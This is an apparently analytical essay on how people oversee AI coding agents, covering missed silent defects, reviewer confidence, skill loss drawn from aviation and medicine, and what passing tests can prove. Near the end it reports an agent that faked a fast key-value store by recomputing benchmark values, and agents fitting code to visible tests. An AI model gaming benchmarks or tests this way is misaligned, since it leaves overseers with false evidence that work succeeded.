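The refund defect shows why a generic test can miss a fault. If a member has an approved charge of $30 and a cancelled charge of $20, the faulty code correctly returns $30, because cancelled charges should not count. Rerunning the supplied example may not expose the fault either. But if the member has an approved charge of $30 and a refund of $30, the code still returns $30 when the answer should be zero. Equal amounts make the mistake hard to overlook. A charge of $50 and a refund of $20 would reveal the same fault, but a tired tester might not notice that $50 is wrong.

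People still caught this defect more often than any other, probably because the task mentions refunds, so anyone who tries each kind of charge will test a refund. Only one person in 12 caught the fault in the class times. Catching it requires thinking of one class that ends at 10:00 and another that starts at 10:00, and knowing that they should stay separate. The function that divides every month by 30 is more like the fault in the class times, since "add refunds for early cancellation" doesn't mention the length of a month.

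### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test inputs, edits and other logged actions to trace how far each case got. They asked whether the person went beyond the compulsory checks, whether the extra checking addressed a risk specific to the task, whether it produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and whether the person recognised the defect and then resolved it.

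| Where the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but didn't recognise the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Resolved it by reading and editing the code | 2 |

(A caption in the paper attributes one of the last two to a generic check.)

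People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so telling them to check would have changed little. In 29 of the 43 failures, people didn't test for any particular risk. They reran an example or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In another nine failures, the person had evidence of the problem in front of them, and in five of those they didn't understand what it meant.

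People resolved 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but the checks were more often relevant. They also read the results better. When they had evidence that revealed the defect, they overlooked the defect in 4 of 15 cases in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second. Learning that code could pass and still be wrong may have helped, but everyone got this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

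Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share resolved.

### Confidence and effort

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved it, and feedback between rounds barely changed their confidence. A manager would have learned almost nothing about whether the code was right by asking them if they were sure.

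Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they resolved. Participants who consistently gave high ratings were not reliably more thorough than those who gave low ones.

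People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing defects after finding them, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have exposed the others. People also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), and may have used it to read and think. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably indicate who would find the defect.

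The paper reports a hit rate but not a false alarm rate, which would show how often participants "corrected" code that was already right. Some of the improvement in the second round could therefore come from participants becoming more willing to suspect any code.

### After a visible failure

People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is consistent with a failure making people alert and a single success making them complacent again.

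The evidence is also thin. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, who all had the tasks in the same order, so a few weaker programmers could have produced much of the gap. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty. But the paper's overall rates imply 14 successes among these 35 cases, not 13, and one case matters in a group this small.

Overall, people resolved about the same share of silent defects whether the defect came before that round's visible failure (39%) or after it (40%). This comparison can't settle the question either, because half of the "before" cases were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a failure in the first.

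### How far the laboratory result carries

We can't infer a bank's hit rate from this experiment, though 39% would be alarming there. Real reviewers know their product and have more at stake, whereas one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The experiment included only seven advanced programmers, and the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. It would have been near 8% with six defects like the one in the class times and near 75% with six like the refund defect.

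Other features of the experiment made the job easier than real work. Each program was a single short function with a complete written brief, while a real change may affect many files and come with no written record of what the company promised. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were also faulty, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, as they usually are at work.

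Students do better when they know that something is wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course who wrote prompts for an AI assistant. Whenever the assistant's code passed the hidden tests, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small, realistic bug. The course had warned students to expect mistakes, and they could run the code and see which tests failed.

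In 2,636 sessions, students more often edited the code directly when the bug was planted and more often rewrote the prompt when their own prompt had caused the failure. Their next attempt was more likely to succeed after a planted bug. So even beginners can often repair nearly correct code once a failing test shows them it is wrong. Pădurean and colleagues didn't test whether the students would have suspected a fault without a failing test. Many students said the exercise made them more careful, but it is unknown whether that lasts once the failing tests are gone.

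### What checking costs

Checking is tiring, even when the assistant helps overall. *When Help Hurts*, a review on CHI 2026 map, a site about a human-computer interaction conference, describes an experiment by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang. Sixty people did three Python tasks without AI or with one of three interfaces to the same model: suggestions in the code, a chat window, or a structured form for requests. AI reduced workload, saved time and made the code correct more often.

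Fan and colleagues also built an index of "verification load" from signs such as failed runs, pauses, rewritten code and switching between windows. Stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load statistically explained part of the rise. A reviewer may therefore check the tenth change of the day less well than the first, though a study of three short tasks in one session can't measure the difference.

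*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports the opposite result, that AI assistance increased workload at every program size and level of experience. The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. Fan and colleagues' participants were writing code, and AI took over much of that work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, people had to understand existing code, so they still had to read it themselves while also comparing the AI's account with their own. An overseer's job is mostly to understand existing code, so AI may save less effort in reviewing code than in producing it.

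In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said they worked harder with AI because they had to answer for its output. One said they had to go through the result "line by line" for that reason.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Not everyone reads the code line by line. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described overseeing agents by setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

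The developers rarely watched the agents work. Most gave them small tasks that finished quickly. Some found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so they stopped it and started again with a better prompt. They put more effort into planning. Several broke work into pieces small enough to test separately, or told the agent which of several approaches to take. Like the design sessions Laycock recommends, such planning can prevent a fault that a later review would miss, if the developer knows which decisions matter.

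Reviewing got harder as the agents wrote more. Developers said they understood the code only superficially, and each time they asked for a correction they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One still read and approved every line. Others relied on shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it did
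- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know

The 30-day refund function would pass all four checks. A plan to "refund the unused part of the month" sounds right, the tests pass, and the two lines of code look tidy. A developer new to billing would have no reason to object. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, but both agents could easily use 30 days.

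Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations to work that is too fast and complex to follow in full. That is fair for prototypes, where several developers said they let the agent do as it liked. It is less reassuring when the code is released, as when one developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". The accounts also come from experienced, heavy users at a time when agents' tasks were smaller than many are now, and nobody measured how many faults the shortcuts let through.

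Developers generally want to keep the final say. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers for *You Shall Not Pass!* and found that most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on it. But the more mentally demanding the task, the more willing they were to let AI make the decisions and to make their own approval optional. The survey measured stated preferences, not behaviour. If developers act on these preferences, they will give up compulsory approval first on demanding work, where faults are likely to be hardest to see.

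## Skill loss and taking over when the software fails

Developers who leave the demanding work to an agent stop practising it. If the agent later gets something badly wrong, they may have to find the fault, and perhaps repair it, with skills they haven't used for months. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse once a machine does the task, and most measurements of it come from fields other than software.

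### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators had once controlled the equipment by hand. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible, leaving them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

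Taking over requires manual skill. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while novices made it swing above and below the target. The fine timing this requires fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a novice. When the process starts to swing, that person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged an adjustment.

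Operators also need to understand how the plant behaves, so that they can work out a response to a situation nobody planned for. People build this understanding by using it and seeing the results, and it gets harder to recall if they rarely use it. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

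People who oversee an automated system usually take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. But they get less practice, because the automation now does the routine work that used to provide it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also expected the harm to be delayed. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, and the plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. The same may be true of software today, because most senior engineers who oversee agents learned to program without them. A company could use agents for years before it noticed any loss of skill.

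The five-page paper contains much more argument than data. One example is a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Later researchers have collected data on parts of the argument.

### How quickly a skill fades

Frank and Kluge's *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018) reports three experiments in which 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Each experiment used a different start-up procedure. The simplest had 13 steps, such as opening valves and waiting for tanks to fill, and a time limit of three minutes. A week after the training, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant again without help.

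Among students who had no refresher, average output of purified gas fell from 337 litres to 83 in the first experiment and from 490 to 44 in the third. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because they compare each student's best attempt after training with their first attempt two weeks later. The table shows the mistakes students made in the final test as a share of the mistakes they could have made.

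| Refresher in the second week | Fixed steps | Steps that depend on a reading | Two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice start-ups, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One start-up, presented as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises about the procedure | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Practice worked best, although chance could explain several of the differences between refreshers. The practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so repetition may matter more than the method. The participants were beginners with two hours of training, and their skills probably fade faster than an expert's.

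Ruhr University Bochum (2022) describes a review by Klostermann, Kluge and others of skill decay in high-risk industries, which found that refreshers as simple as watching a video can help. Less experienced workers gained more from practical exercises than from going over the material in their heads. Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that people keep what they have learned but lose access to it. If that is right, a rusty veteran programmer should need much less time to recover a skill than a beginner needs to learn it.

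However, all the students rehearsed the procedure they later had to perform. A reviewer looking for a silent defect doesn't know in advance what it will be. Bainbridge saw this problem with simulators, which can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies.

### What airline pilots keep

The best evidence on experts comes from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). Sixteen airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers recorded their errors.

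Most of the pilots still flew well by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells pilots which control movements to make) turned off. They mostly held their course, altitude and speed, but they were a little rusty. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed after 12 of 32 abandoned landings.

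The pilots did worse at the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts, a skill none of them still practised, only one completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point where they should have broken off the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all could operate the radio equipment, but they failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

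Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the failure warnings. When they blocked the airspeed system, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 15 still flew slowly enough to set off the warning of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Eight set it off at least four times. With a faulty altimeter, five pilots suspected a fault but didn't compare the altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude.

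Pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

Nobody had tested these pilots when they still navigated by hand, so the decline is an inference from their reports that they had once trained thoroughly. They had also practised some skills more than others, since 11 of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues cite, avoided this unequal practice by training pilots and then stopping them from flying altogether for four months. These pilots' handling of the controls held up well, while their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

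Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that following along with the automation preserves pilots' thinking skills, though weaker pilots may just be worse at concentrating.

Either way, the comparison with pilots is unfavourable for programmers, because the skills pilots kept were largely hand-eye coordination, and programming needs little of that beyond typing.

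### Taking over in the middle of a problem

Someone with all the necessary skills can still take over badly if they haven't been following what the machine was doing. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that advises on decisions or makes them, for a navigation task. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer awareness of the situation. People who had kept more control lost less awareness, and Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss to people watching passively instead of working out the problem themselves.

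Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this kind in 2014. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was clearest when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Coding agents go further, since they both choose changes and make them. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls the general pattern an automation conundrum: the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over.

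The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over suddenly and lacked the skills they needed. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, making the readings unreliable. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night and at high altitude. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, one pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The pilots could have saved the aircraft by lowering the nose soon enough.

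The blocked tubes gave false readings for less than a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out what was happening without having seen how it began. By then the instruments were misleading, because at very low speeds the computers rejected the sensor readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could therefore set the warning off again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

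The co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed, so it would be wrong to blame the crash on skill loss alone. The BEA found that they had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

An engineer whom an alarm wakes because customers can't pay is in a similar position, with less at stake. They have to learn what the program normally does while working out what it is doing wrong. If an agent wrote the payment code and nobody read it, there may also be no colleague to call who knows more. (This is cognitive debt falling due at a bad moment.)

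### Doctors without their AI

The most discussed evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors whose centres had introduced an AI system to help find adenomas. The doctors detected adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it afterwards.

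*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections to the study. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a study of this size could miss a real fall.

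An earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI didn't improve detection. Margondai and colleagues say this complicates the idea that doctors came to depend on it, but people can rely on a tool that doesn't help them. A doctor who expects the system to mark any growth may search less carefully, even if the system finds nothing the doctor would have missed.

If the fall was real, "deskilling" could mean that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma, or that they got out of the habit of searching hard. A habit might return within days of switching the system off. The study can't separate these two explanations. In 2026, Margondai and colleagues still described the field evidence for AI-related skill loss as consisting of this one contested study.

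Older technologies have had mixed effects on skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills, but also a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. Most experiments on generative AI are short. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early studies do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using AI.

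### Skills that never form

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin published a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Only some could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) note in *Managing the Human Fallback* that the AI users gained little speed on average and did worse at reading and debugging code.

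In this trial, the developers who used AI learned less about the library while it was helping them. None of the developers had known the library beforehand, so the trial isn't evidence of skill loss, though people often cite it that way. We can't tell from the trial whether an engineer who already knew the library would forget it, or whether the AI users would have caught up after a few weeks of work. Singh and colleagues describe a similar result in schools, where students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems but then scored lower without it than classmates who had never had it.

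Someone who has lost access to a skill may need only a refresher, but someone who never learned it has to be taught from the start. A company full of rusty senior engineers could probably recover in a few months, while one whose junior engineers had never debugged a program by hand would need years, and somebody left to teach them.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, a problem the company calls a "paradox of supervision". One said that Claude now takes them straight to the problem, whereas when they debugged by hand they also read documentation and code unrelated to the bug, and so learned how the system worked. Bainbridge thought people acquire this kind of general understanding only through use.

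A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like. They had developed that ability "the hard way" and said they would worry more if they were just starting out. Another sometimes does a task by hand that Claude could certainly do, to stay sharp. Others weren't concerned. One said they were "for sure atrophying" but expected the skills to come back if needed.

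Nobody tested these engineers, so the survey records only their impressions. Their answers weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so most were still getting plenty of practice. They may be getting much less with the agents of late 2026.

### Do reviewers need to write code?

If Bainbridge is right, people who stop writing code should slowly get worse at reviewing it. This prediction assumes that writing code builds skills reviewers use, that those skills fade without practice, and that reviewing doesn't provide enough practice to maintain them.

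The first condition has decent support. Shen and Tamkin's developers learned less about reading and debugging when AI did more of the work, and advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved far more silent defects than beginners. The evidence on skill fading comes from pilots and plant operators and suggests thinking skills are the more vulnerable ones.

The third condition is the doubtful one. A pilot who watches the flight computer isn't practicing navigation, but a reviewer who works through a change line by line does much of a programmer's work and may lose very little skill. Someone who skims the agent's summary and clicks "approve" gets almost no practice, so the claim about skill loss is most plausible for overseers who have stopped reading code as well as writing it.

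Even careful reviewers get less feedback than authors. A programmer who makes a mistake with dates often sees the program fail within minutes and remembers it the next time they work with dates, while a reviewer who misses the same mistake may never find out. Studying past incidents could replace some of this experience, if the company records them well.

Margondai and colleagues say that the evidence on skill loss in software engineering is limited to industry data and self-reports, and that there is no causal evidence yet. A direct test would randomly assign half of a group of experienced programmers to keep writing some code by hand for a year, while the other half only directed agents and reviewed their changes. Both groups would review unfamiliar code, some of it faulty, at the start and end of the year.

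To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 50% to 40%, a trial would need each group to judge about 385 faulty changes. If each programmer judged ten, each group would need roughly 40 programmers, and somewhat more in practice because one person's results tend to be similar. Several software companies could run such a trial with their own staff. Comparing engineers with managers who stopped coding years ago would be cheaper but much less informative, because the two groups differ in too many other ways.

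### Rolling back instead of taking over

Bainbridge thought that a process should shut down automatically after a failure if shutting down is simple and cheap. Aircraft are a hard case because they can't stop in the air. When a process can't easily stop, operators who have several minutes can work out what is happening. If they have only seconds, a reliable automatic response is essential, and she thought nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

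A lot of software is easy to recover after a failure. An engineer who sees errors after a release can often restore the previous version without knowing what went wrong, and look for the cause later. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, releases its own software every hour. Its *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* says that 12 to 14 releases carry about 70 changes on a typical workday, and that engineers reverse one to three of those changes. They usually remove a bad change within the hour. Feature flags, which are switches inside the program, can also turn off a single change without reversing the rest of the release.

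Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that as agents wrote more of the company's code, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to 74 in April 2026. By June, at least 82.6% of new lines came from changes involving AI. The number of incidents also rose.

| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | about 18.5 | 1.0 |
| January to March 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
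| April to June 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

The company had 85 incidents over the two quarters of 2026, about 2.3 times the 2024 rate, and says it merged about 2.5 times as many changes. So each change seems to have been about as risky as before. We can't tell from one company's counts what would have happened without AI, and the counts exclude defects that nobody has discovered.

Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database, and credits the safeguards it already had. But it doesn't say how long incidents lasted or how serious they were, so we can't tell whether engineers have become better or worse at dealing with them. It does mention strain on the teams involved. The extra incidents may have given engineers more practice, as Bainbridge noted frequent alarms do for operators. Engineers may be most at risk of losing their skills at companies where agents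 rarely cause trouble.

Agents can also help with diagnosis, because they can search logs and code far faster than a person and don't need half an hour to get a feel for the system. Honeycomb says that AI sometimes found the cause of an incident quickly and sometimes sent engineers after "a confident, wrong answer", but it doesn't say how often either happened.

Someone therefore has to judge the agent's explanation. In one of Honeycomb's code reviews, an automated reviewer reported a serious timing fault in a cache, a temporary store of data. A senior engineer, Ian Wilkes, knew that this cache held only directory names and that the fault couldn't occur there. Without him, the team might have spent time fixing a problem that didn't exist. During an incident, a mistake like that would also prolong the failure.

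A team can keep such knowledge by continuing to review code by hand. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* describes a team that did so despite having many AI-written changes to review. It reports that the team kept its speed, shared knowledge better and came to feel collectively responsible for the system. This is one team's account of its own choice, but it fits Houck's argument for review as a way to share knowledge.

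Rolling back works only if someone notices the fault and a sound version exists to return to. If the refund function has divided by 30 for a year, last week's version has the same fault, and last year's lacks every feature added since. Restoring old code also doesn't recover money already paid out or recall emails and leaked passwords. In these cases somebody has to understand the program well enough to repair it and to work out what harm it has done. The same is true of software that runs a car or a medical device, where rolling back may take too long.

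### Whether the old skills are still needed

Some engineers Anthropic interviewed think the worry about losing skills is misplaced. Early programmers managed the computer's memory by hand and wrote in languages close to the machine's own. Newer languages automated that work, and most programmers lost a deep understanding of it, but people kept building software. The same may now be happening to writing code. One engineer objected to the phrase "getting rusty" because it implies that coding will go back to how it was, and they don't think it will.

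Practising writing code by hand just to prepare for emergencies would be a poor use of time. If one agent fails or its provider has an outage, a company can usually switch to another. A team that depends on agents for most of its output couldn't write that much code by hand anyway.

The comparison with compilers is less convincing when applied to supervision. Programmers could stop reading compiler output because their own source code determined what the program would do. A request to an agent leaves some decisions open, such as how long a month is, and an overseer still has to notice them and know how programs tend to go wrong. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that seeing the problem took experience. A colleague worried much less about being able to code alone than about being able to use AI safely.

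Practice may not preserve that ability forever. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes better decisions than a person can, the person cannot check its individual decisions and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. An engineer who keeps practising debugging will catch fewer and fewer errors as the agent becomes better at debugging than they are. It will still be useful to know what the company promised its customers, but practising basic coding doesn't teach that.

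Singh and colleagues built an economic model of a firm whose AI usually outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Involving workers lowers output now but preserves their skills. If the firm only wants workers who can take over when the AI fails, it involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can change jobs, the firm may favour its more skilled ones instead, since they are drawn to work that builds their skills. The model contains no data on real firms, but it is a reason not to assume that companies will preserve the skills that safe oversight needs. A firm weighs only its own losses, and some of the harm from a missed fault falls on its customers.

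Practice needn't take experienced people much time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. For a programmer, working without an agent one afternoon every two weeks would take about 5% of working time. That might be enough to keep an old skill usable, although nobody has tested it on programmers. Beginners would need far more practice because they don't have the skill yet. Singh and colleagues mention that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

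## Judging software by tests, proofs and the agent's own report

An overseer who can't read the code, or doesn't have time to, can still ask for evidence that it works. Some experienced programmers have tried relying on such evidence alone. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, the author of *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable programs, announced a strategy of reading none of the code his agents wrote. He surrounded the agents with tests and quality checks instead, and reported very high confidence in the results. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the post and notes that Martin has since backed away from part of this approach. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code was correct, but soon reflected that reading code had never guaranteed its correctness either.

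### Code that everyone trusts unread

Even careful overseers trust a lot of code they haven't read. Someone who studies both lines of the refund function hasn't studied the Python interpreter that runs them, the operating system underneath or the library that sends the payment. Programmers stopped reading compiler output decades ago, and few would go back. Reviewers also miss many faults in the code they do read. Seemann compares relying on unread code to relying on self-driving cars, which only have to be better than human drivers. Seemann doesn't claim that agents already meet that standard, but sees no inherent barrier to a process in which nobody reads the code.

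This is a good argument against treating reading as the only acceptable evidence. But people came to trust compilers for reasons that can't yet apply to a new program.

One reason to trust a compiler is that it behaves predictably. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay by a software security company, points out that a compiler may rearrange a program to make it faster but must preserve what the program does. If the compiler accidentally changes that, everyone agrees it has a bug. But a language model given the same request twice may write two different programs.

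*Nondeterminism's not the problem* disputes this diagnosis. It argues that the rules of a programming language define what source code means, while a prompt has no such defined meaning. That explains the refund error better. An agent that divided by 30 every time would be predictable but still wrong, and "add refunds for early cancellation" has no defined meaning for the agent to violate. An example from Trail of Bits supports this view. Three leading models of late 2025 translated a tiny function, which adds 1 to a whole number, from C into Python. All three gave the same answer, with no mention that the number can grow without limit in Python, while C doesn't define what happens when it gets too big for its storage.

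Compilers also have a stable specification, so programmers can look up what a line of code should do. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* observes that when a program surprises its author, the author has far more often misunderstood a detail of the language than found a bug in the compiler. For the refund function, the only specification may be a one-line request.

A third advantage of popular compilers and libraries is their huge number of independent users, who run the code on different data, report what breaks, and all benefit from each repair. A date library with a million users has handled February dates many times. The refund function serves only one company's customers, most of whom won't report receiving an extra dollar. But wide use doesn't always expose serious flaws quickly. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, had gone unnoticed for about two years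 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on.

A newly generated program can acquire some of this. Once an agent has written the refund function, the function behaves as predictably as any other code, and the company would learn something about it from a year of varied use. But the next edit can invalidate that knowledge. Trail of Bits suggests having models assemble well-tested parts, such as an existing login module, instead of writing their own. A date library could likewise supply the length of each month, if the agent or the overseer realises that the length matters.

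Osmani (2026) points out in *The Code Nobody Reads* that an agent is harder to certify than older code generators because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. Trust in unread code therefore has to come from checking each thing the agent produces.

### What passing tests establish

Suppose a program fails on some share *p* of the inputs it receives in real use. If someone picks *n* of those inputs at random, the chance that the program handles all of them correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass 3,000 such tests about 5% of the time. So if all 3,000 pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The general rule is:

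upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests passed

The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. (The same rule gave the 1.5% limit for the overseer who had approved 200 changes without hearing of a fault.)

| Tests passed, with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
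| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Random tests of this kind would expose the refund error almost immediately, even if nobody suspected that month lengths were a problem. The function gives a wrong answer for nearly every cancellation in the eight months that don't have 30 days. If cancellations are spread evenly over the year, the chance that ten random ones all fall in the other four months is about 1 in 59,000.

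However, each test needs a correct answer to compare the function's result with. Someone who knows what the company promised could work out ten refunds by hand in a few minutes. If the agent works out the expected answers, it may use the same 30-day rule as the code, and then all 3,000 tests will pass but show only that the function reliably divides by 30.

Even people who carefully write their tests first can leave out one they need. Seemann considers this the most common mistake in test-first programming, and one that the programmer may not notice. An agent's tests can have such gaps too. *building sqlite with a small swarm* describes how a programmer had several AI models build a small database engine modelled on SQLite, a widely used database. The engine came to about 19,000 lines and passed all 282 of its AI-written tests. The programmer was so sure that the engine would fail SQLite's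 own tests that they didn't run them. One reader objected that it joined a missing value to the word "hello" and returned "NULLhello", when the result should have been a missing value.

The rule also describes average use, and some of the worst faults are rare. If one cancellation in 100,000 triggers a fault, 3,000 random tests have only a 3% chance of including one. The program would still fail less than once in 1,000 uses, as calculated, but that limit doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. It is even less reassuring about attackers, who deliberately look for inputs that may never occur in a year of honest use, such as a file path that contains ".." to escape from its folder.

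Strictly speaking, the count also returns to zero whenever the code changes. A team should rerun its old tests after each edit, but an agent that can see those tests may have tailored the new code to them.

That is a problem because the calculation assumes that the tests had no influence on the program. Suppose every draft an agent writes is faulty, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing the tests. If the agent writes only one draft, a faulty program gets through 1% of the time. If it keeps trying until a draft passes, up to a limit of 100, that rises to 63%, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the program works.

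Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a blogger's notes from an invitation-only conference on data systems, recounts an extreme case that the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica described. Researchers asked an agent to build the fastest key-value store it could, meaning a simple database that saves each value under a name. One version was six times faster than anything before it. The agent had found that the benchmark used a formula to generate values from their names, so its store recalculated each value on request instead of saving it. The store would have passed more tests from the same benchmark, even though it couldn't store anything.

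Teams can guard against this by hiding some tests from the agent until the end, and by taking the expected answers from somewhere other than the code. They can also check the tests with mutation testing, one of the methods on Martin's list, which makes small changes to the code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and counts how many of them the tests detect. This finds code that is poorly tested. It is less useful when the code leaves out a case, such as February, because there is no line for that case to change.

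For some software, no practical amount of testing is enough. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued this in 1993 about software that people's lives depend on, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for the most dangerous failures in aviation is one per billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

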